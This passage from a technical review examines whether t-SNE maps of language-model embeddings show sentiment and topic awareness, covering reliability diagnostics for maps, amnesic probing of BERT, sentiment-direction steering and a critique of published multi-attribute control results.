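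The choice between distance consistency and the Calinski-Harabasz index affects how early Label-Continuity detects exaggerated gaps. In one test, a map of six separate discs stayed fixed while the corresponding six balls were moved together in 100 dimensions. The map's silhouette score didn't change, because it ignores the original data. Label-Continuity fell, as it should, but the distance consistency version fell only when the balls had almost completely merged. The Calinski-Harabasz version fell earlier, so it is the better choice for detecting these gaps.

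### Finding the unreliable parts of a map

*Unveiling High-dimensional Backstage* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reviews 133 papers on unreliable analysis with projections and finds far more work on new projection methods than on evaluating or interpreting them. Several diagnostics do exist, and some can identify individual points that a reader shouldn't trust.

One check applies before t-SNE draws anything. *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* defines precision as the share of a point's neighbour probability that goes to points with the same label:

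$$\text{precision}(i) = \frac{\sum_{j:\,\ell_j = \ell_i} p_{ij}}{\sum_{j \neq i} p_{ij}}$$

In the four-sentence example, precision is 0.227/(0.227 + 2 × 0.0113), or 0.91. If precision is low, the map has little basis for separating the labels. If precision is high and the colours still mix, the cause is probably how t-SNE arranged the points. A low perplexity tends to raise precision, so the paper pairs precision with recall, the share of same-label points that count as neighbours.

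*Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods* (Liu, Ma and Zhong, 2024) examines where t-SNE would put one extra vector if every other point on the map stayed in place. A small change to the vector should move its point only slightly, but sometimes the point jumps.

A t-SNE map can show an ambiguous sentence as a clear case. Suppose the vector for "Great food, terrible service" is exactly halfway between the positive and negative groups, which are 40 units apart on the map. The attraction part of the t-SNE loss depends on the average of $\ln(1 + d^2)$ over the sentence's neighbours. In the middle of the map, 20 units from both groups, this average is ln 401, or 6.0. Inside one group, it is about 3.7, half of ln 1,601, because only half the neighbours are 40 units away. Repulsion from the group adds roughly 1, so the loss is still lower in either group than in the middle.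 A tiny change in the vector then decides which group the sentence joins.

Liu, Ma and Zhong identify this kind of jump as a source of exaggerated separation between groups. Another kind creates false small-scale structure, which is a particular risk at low perplexity. They give each point two scores:

- The perturbation score measures how far a point moves when its original vector changes a little. High scores mark points that the map may have placed in a group too confidently.
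- The singularity score is high where the loss is nearly flat around a point, so that its position is poorly determined. High scores mark places where the map may have broken a continuous group into fragments.

The singularity scores also help with choosing the perplexity. Liu, Ma and Zhong recommend the "elbow", the value beyond which raising the perplexity brings little improvement.

Biologists have developed similar checks for maps of cells and genes. *Visualizing stability* (2026) scores each point by how much its position changes when the data change. On a map of 1,000 immune cells, the most sensitive points were at the border between two similar types of T cell. *Statistical method scDEED for detecting dubious 2D single-cell embeddings* shuffles each gene's values among the cells, which destroys the relations between genes, and maps the shuffled data with the same settings. The equivalent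 for sentence vectors is to shuffle each coordinate's values among the sentences.

To check for random variation, *Unravelling population structure heterogeneity within the genome of the malaria vector* ran t-SNE from 30 random starts and counted how many different genes appeared among a gene's nearest neighbours across the maps. With five neighbours per map, the count is 5 if every map gives the same neighbours and 150 if no two maps share any. None of these checks requires labels, so they can detect an unstable map but not whether an apparent separation by sentiment is actually a separation by topic.

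### A protocol for sentiment and topic

A researcher who wants to claim that a model separates sentiment can combine these measurements. Each step answers a specific objection:

| Step | Objection it answers |
|---|---|
| Fix the layer, the averaging method and the token mask in advance | The researcher chose the version that looked best |
| Use held-out sentences, with no document in both the training and test data | The network or the probe memorised the examples |
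| Balance sentiment across topics and sources | The points separate by topic or source |
| Repeat everything on the untuned model | The separation was there before training |
| Repeat the scoring with labels shuffled within each topic | Class sizes or topic alone produce the score |
| Give an interval for every score | The difference is noise |
| Show PCA next to t-SNE, with several seeds and perplexities | The picture depends on the projection |

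The first step matters because a model with 24 layers and three averaging methods offers 72 versions to choose from. If the versions are equally good and each accuracy has a standard error of 1.5 points, the best of 72 independent results would be about 3.6 points too high. The real bias would be smaller because neighbouring layers give similar results. Researchers who don't know which layer to use can choose it on a separate set of sentences.

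The untuned model should process the same sentences with the same layer and averaging method. A copy trained on shuffled labels is a useful second baseline.

A probe with 90% accuracy on 400 independent test sentences has a 95% interval of about ±3 points. Intervals for neighbour scores are harder to calculate because sentences share neighbours, and resampling whole documents is safer than treating every sentence as independent. Training the probe several times shows how much the result depends on its starting weights.

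Running t-SNE from five random starts at each of three perplexities (10, 30 and 50) gives 15 maps, which fit in an appendix. The published figure should use settings the researcher chose beforehand.

The following scores are invented. Two frameworks, A and B, fine-tune the same base model. The published map for each shows two clean groups in which about one point in ten has the wrong colour. The original sample has 1,000 held-out sentences, in which 90% of the food sentences are positive and 90% of the politics sentences are negative. The balanced sample has 250 sentences for each combination of topic and sentiment. The scores are percentages with 95% intervals.

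| Invented scores | Base model | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour agreement, original sample | 70 ± 2 | 82 ± 2 | 82 ± 2 |
| The same, labels shuffled within topic | 66 ± 2 | 63 ± 2 | 82 ± 2 |
| Neighbour agreement, balanced sample | 58 ± 2 | 82 ± 2 | 50 ± 2 |
| Linear probe, balanced sample | 81 ± 2 | 90 ± 2 | 64 ± 3 |

On the original sample, A and B have the same neighbour agreement, and their maps look the same. Shuffling the labels within each topic lowers A's score by 19 points but does not change B's, so B's neighbours share a topic and agree on sentiment only because topic and sentiment are correlated. On the balanced sample, B's score falls to chance and A's does not change.

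These results therefore support the claim that A's training made sentences of the same sentiment closer neighbours. But most of the information about sentiment was already in the base model, where a linear probe reached 81%. B's map shows topics, and B's fine-tuning made sentiment harder to read.

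## Does separation show that the model can use the attribute?

Calling a generator attribute-aware makes three claims: the attribute can be read from the generator's vectors, the generator relies on that information when generating text, and it produces the attribute when a user asks for it. Separated colours on a t-SNE map support only the first claim.

Separation doesn't show that the model can use sentiment, because the layer that predicts the next word could give zero weight to the coordinate that encodes it. A linear probe would then recover the sentiment perfectly, but flipping the coordinate would leave every output unchanged.

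The third claim doesn't follow from the second either. A model that continues a gloomy review in the same tone relies on sentiment, but it may keep that tone even when a user asks for a joyful one.

### Readable but unused

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, says the way researchers build probes explains why a probe can find information that the model doesn't use. They train the model, freeze it, and then train the probe on the model's vectors for a different task. The probe's accuracy is calculated without the model's own output, so it can't show whether the model uses what the probe found.

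Belinkov reviews experiments with mixed results. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained models on data in which a linguistic property had the same value in every example, so it couldn't help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the models' vectors. Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe for singular and plural verbs to adjust a language model's vectors, and the model then did better on sentences that test verb agreement, so the probe had evidently found something the model uses. To find out whether a model uses a property, Belinkov recommends intervening on the vectors.

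Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, do this by deleting a property and measuring the damage. They tested how well BERT predicts words:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the vectors that BERT passes to its word-prediction layer.
2. Remove the directions that the classifier relied on.
3. Repeat with new classifiers until none beats guessing the most common label by more than one point.
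4. Pass the changed vectors to the word-prediction layer and measure its accuracy.

Removing any directions from BERT's 768-dimensional representations can hurt its predictions, so the study also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Word prediction without the property | Word prediction without random directions |
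|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 738 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 585 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 264 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Names of people, places and so on | 133 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes found the phrase boundaries with 83% to 85% accuracy, compared with about 59% for guessing, but deleting the boundary information did not make BERT worse at predicting words. The input in this test included the words BERT had to predict, which made the task easy. When Elazar and colleagues hid those words, as in BERT's training, its accuracy was 57.7% before any deletion. Deleting information about phrase starts lowered it by 0.8 points, and deleting information about phrase ends lowered it by 1.5. These drops are slightly larger than those from random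 deletion, so BERT may use phrase boundaries a little.

The result for grammatical role is weaker than it looks, because deleting any 738 of the 768 directions ruins word prediction. With hidden words, the real and random deletions gave identical scores. The evidence that the model uses parts of speech is much clearer.

Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between a property's probe accuracy and its importance for word prediction. Six properties are too few to rule out a correlation, but the result for phrase boundaries shows that high probe accuracy doesn't guarantee that the model uses the property.

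The test only covers the model's computation after the deletion. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers but not at the end. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) is about better ways to delete. LEACE, the erasure method described earlier, needs at most 40 directions for the 41 grammatical roles, so a comparison with random deletion would be far more informative.

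### Removing, swapping and adding a sentiment direction

Sentiment allows a simpler intervention, because a single direction often captures much of it. One way to find the direction is to subtract the average vector of negative examples from that of positive ones and scale the result to length 1. Call it $v$. A hidden state $h$ then has a sentiment score of $h \cdot v$, and researchers can change that score in three ways:

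$$\text{remove: } h - (h \cdot v)\,v \qquad \text{swap: } h + (h' \cdot v - h \cdot v)\,v \qquad \text{add: } h + \alpha v$$

$h'$ comes from a text with the opposite sentiment, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the addition. Suppose a positive text scores 3 and its negative counterpart scores −3. Removal changes the positive text's score to 0, while swapping or adding with $\alpha = -6$ changes it to −3. All three edits leave the part of the embedding at right angles to $v$ unchanged.

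In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023), Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues tried all three on GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of small language models. They found the directions using short template reviews ("I thought this movie was...") and then tested them on real film reviews.

The removal test used reviews whose sentiment Pythia-2.8b classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. Removing the sentiment direction at every token and layer lowered it to 62%, while removing random directions changed it by less than 1%. Guessing would give 50%, so the model lost 76% of its advantage over chance. Removing the direction only at commas lowered accuracy by 18 points. A comma has no sentiment of its own, so the sentiment represented there must have come from other words. This is another reason averaging may dilute sentiment less than a count of emotional words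 would suggest.

In the swap test, the best direction flipped Pythia-1.4b's answer for 53.5% of real reviews, compared with 0.6% for a random direction. Tigges and colleagues found this direction by searching for the one that most affected the output. The direction from an ordinary linear probe flipped only 16.8%.

Yet in GPT-2 small, these two methods gave similar directions (a cosine of 0.87), and the probe's direction was slightly better at picking out positive and negative words (89% accuracy against 86%). Although the results being compared come from two different models, they suggest that the direction from which sentiment is easiest to read need not be the one that affects the output most. Tigges and colleagues warn that the search method can overfit, but this is less of a worry here because the direction came from templates and was tested on real reviews.

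Finally, they added the direction while GPT-2 continued a very positive film review. The more they pushed towards negative sentiment, the more negative the continuations became, and the text stayed fairly coherent.

In *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) asked how much of sentiment a single direction captures. They used GPT-4o to write 3,536 texts about 221 events, giving each event a good and a bad outcome in four tones and for four audiences. The positive and negative versions therefore matched in event, tone and audience.

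In Llama, Mistral and Gemma models, the direction learned from one set of events pointed almost exactly the same way as the average difference between positive and negative vectors for new events (median cosines of 0.95 to 0.98). But for a typical individual pair, removing that direction left 83% to 91% of the length of the difference. Some of what remained must reflect incidental wording, and some of it followed tone and audience more closely than it would if the labels were shuffled.

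t-SNE uses the whole distance between embeddings, but the shared sentiment direction accounted for only 17% to 30% of the squared distance within a pair. Even with well-matched texts, most of the distance between two points may come from something other than that direction.

Du and colleagues also steered the tone of Llama's output, after removing the sentiment component from the tone direction. GPT-4o judged the steered text closer to the target tone in 92.8% of comparisons, and 150 of 152 outputs kept the requested sentiment. This is direct evidence that tone can change without changing sentiment, though the prompt also stated whether the outcome was good or bad, which must have helped preserve the sentiment.

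### Steering sentiment and topic together

Most steering studies still deal with one attribute at a time, according to *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (2026). Combining attributes is hard because adding their directions often causes interference or makes the text less fluent, as *Beyond Linear Steering* (2025) notes.

In *Steering Without Breaking*, Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026) steered sentiment and topic together in four diffusion language models. These models start from noise or masked text and refine all positions in parallel over many steps. Zhou and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a hidden state into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. They selected features whose activity differed between positive and negative film reviews, or between sports and business news, and shifted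 them during generation towards positive sentiment and sport.

Classifiers then gave their confidence that the text had the requested attributes, and a judge model rated its fluency from 1 to 5. The table shows the results for a version that steers only during the steps when the attributes take shape:

| Model | Fluency, no steering | Fluency, positive | Fluency, sport | Fluency, both | Average confidence, both |
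|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDLM | 2.32 | 2.06 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 99.1% |
| SEDD | 2.23 | 2.23 | 2.01 | 2.00 | 92.5% |
| LLaDA | 3.56 | 3.44 | 2.70 | 2.85 | 92.8% |
| DREAM | 3.75 | 3.59 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 99.8% |

If the confidences were success rates, an average of 92.5% over the two attributes would mean that at least 85% of outputs had both, so the average could not be hiding many failures on one of them. Features chosen because they distinguish the attributes can therefore also control them, even in combination.

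A perfect control score evidently doesn't mean that the text is readable, though. When Zhou and colleagues steered DREAM towards sport alone, the classifier's confidence was 100%, but the fluency score was 1.00, which the scale defines as incoherent gibberish. They had picked the strength that gave the highest confidence within set quality limits, so milder steering would have damaged the text less.

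Steering also changed attributes it was not meant to change. In MDLM, the average unwanted shift was 57 percentage points with constant steering and 33 with a schedule that follows each attribute's development. The topic features distinguished their classes two to three times as strongly as the sentiment features did, so steering both with equal strength pushes topic too strongly and sentiment too weakly.

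LLaDA and DREAM can also be prompted with instructions. Over four combinations of sentiment, topic and style, prompting gave average confidences of 57% for LLaDA and 54% for DREAM, compared with 77% and 96% for steering with the schedule. But the prompted text was more fluent, scoring 3.19 against 2.75 for LLaDA and 3.41 against 1.34 for DREAM.

Studies of ordinary language models report similar side effects. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) covers traits such as personality rather than sentiment. Its steered text scored 44.0 for relevance and 49.3 for coherence, while two ways of prompting scored 78.6 and 82.4 for relevance and about 88 for coherence. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes earlier findings that some inputs don't respond to steering, or move in the wrong direction, even when the average effect looks good.

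Human ratings in *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (2026) show that steering success also depends on the emotion. The target emotion explained 62% of the variation in ratings of joy but only 4% for surprise, measured by partial eta squared, which excludes variation explained by the other factors. Steering strength explained 49% of the variation in comprehensibility ratings, more than it did for any emotion.

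Newer evaluations therefore measure both how well steering controls the output and how much it damages the model. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) compares the model at each steering strength with the unsteered model, for up to 500 concepts, on measures including fluency, relevance to the instruction and general knowledge. *Steering Under Compression* (2026) checks how well a model still solves school maths problems as steering towards positive or negative sentiment gets stronger.

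### The maps next to the control scores

Zhang and colleagues took the clean groups on their map as support for DASC's strong controllability, but their test with imposed emotions is much better evidence. In the ordinary test, DASC's emotion accuracy was 86.07%, compared with 46.31% for the same language model fine-tuned without control.

When DASC was asked for each of the eight emotions in turn for every conversation, it scored 65.38%. A model that ignored the request would be right once in eight times, or 12.5%. DASC therefore beat a model without control by 53 points in this test and by 40 in the ordinary one, which makes the lower score the stronger result.

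The imposed test also intervenes on the kind of vector that the map shows. Within a conversation, only the requested emotion changed, which changed the matrix that computes the context embeddings. The change of matrix must therefore have caused any change in the reply.

However, the scores give little reason to credit DASC's shared attribute space for this control. Director, a rival with a separate classifier layer for each attribute and no shared space, scored 86.73% on the ordinary test and 61.88% with imposed emotions. DASC's lead in the second test is 28 of 800 replies, which could be chance. Human judges did find DASC's replies more sensible, rating them 2.82 out of 4 against Director's 2.27. They didn't rate emotion in this test, so DASC's 65.38% comes entirely from the classifier that had labelled its training data.

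Zhu and colleagues claim superior control over multiple attributes, and their scores allow a direct check. The last column of this table shows how often both attributes would be right if failures on sentiment and topic were independent:

| Version of Qwen2-7B-Instruct | Sentiment | Topic | Both | Both, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 85.9 | 91.2 | 62.4 | 78.3 |
| Ordinary LoRA | 91.0 | 93.6 | 73.6 | 85.2 |
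| Full fine-tuning | 93.7 | 93.2 | 75.6 | 87.3 |
| The framework | 91.8 | 92.7 | 77.2 | 85.1 |
| The framework, gated by hidden states | 92.2 | 92.5 | 72.4 | 85.3 |

The framework did slightly worse than full fine-tuning on sentiment alone and topic alone, and better only when the request combined them. The maps can't explain this advantage because each one shows a single aspect.

With 1,000 prompts per task, a lead of 1.6 points could be sampling error. Across the five models that Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned, the framework beat full fine-tuning on the combined task on four, by 0.5 to 3.0 points, and lost by 1.5 points on Gemma-2-9B. This is modest evidence that the framework improves joint control, but it scored lower than full fine-tuning on topic alone for four of the five models, so the results don't support a claim of better topic control.

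The last row of the table is a variant where the gating function uses the hidden states instead of the aspect's label. The separate scores barely moved, but the combined score fell by 4.8 points. Joint control can therefore get much worse while the model handles each aspect about as well as before, and a separate map for each aspect might look just as clean.

The ablation by Zhu and colleagues comes closest to testing whether separation helps. Removing the attribute-aware loss (the exclusion and gap losses together) lowered the six-task average by 0.67 points on Qwen2-7B and 1.57 on Gemma-2-9B. The combined task's score could have fallen by 4.0 points on Qwen2-7B and 9.4 on Gemma-2-9B if it accounted for the whole drop, or not changed at all if the drop came from length or keywords. Zhu and colleagues published no t-SNE plots of the versions without the loss, so it is unclear whether the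 groups became less distinct when the scores fell.

With both the attribute-aware and aspect-adaptive losses removed, Qwen2-7B still averaged 81.83, compared with 81.54 for full fine-tuning. On that model, the framework's lead doesn't depend on a loss that arranges the vectors in a particular way.

Outside classifiers produced all the sentiment and topic scores, and two of the three were built for tweets. The fine-tuned Qwen2-7B beat GPT-4 on the combined task by 77.2 to 70.2, although GPT-4 had written the training data. Qwen may follow combined requests better, or it may express the attributes more obviously, which suits the classifiers. Human ratings of a few hundred outputs would help determine which explanation is right.

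The scores also do not show that the generator relies on the separated vectors. An amnesic test could check this at the last block, where the attribute losses act. Researchers would remove the directions that distinguish joy from the other emotions, ask for joyful text, and compare the success rate with the rate after removing random directions. If both removals had the same effect, the generator would not be using the joy directions at that block to produce joyful text, even if the map showed cleanly separated groups.
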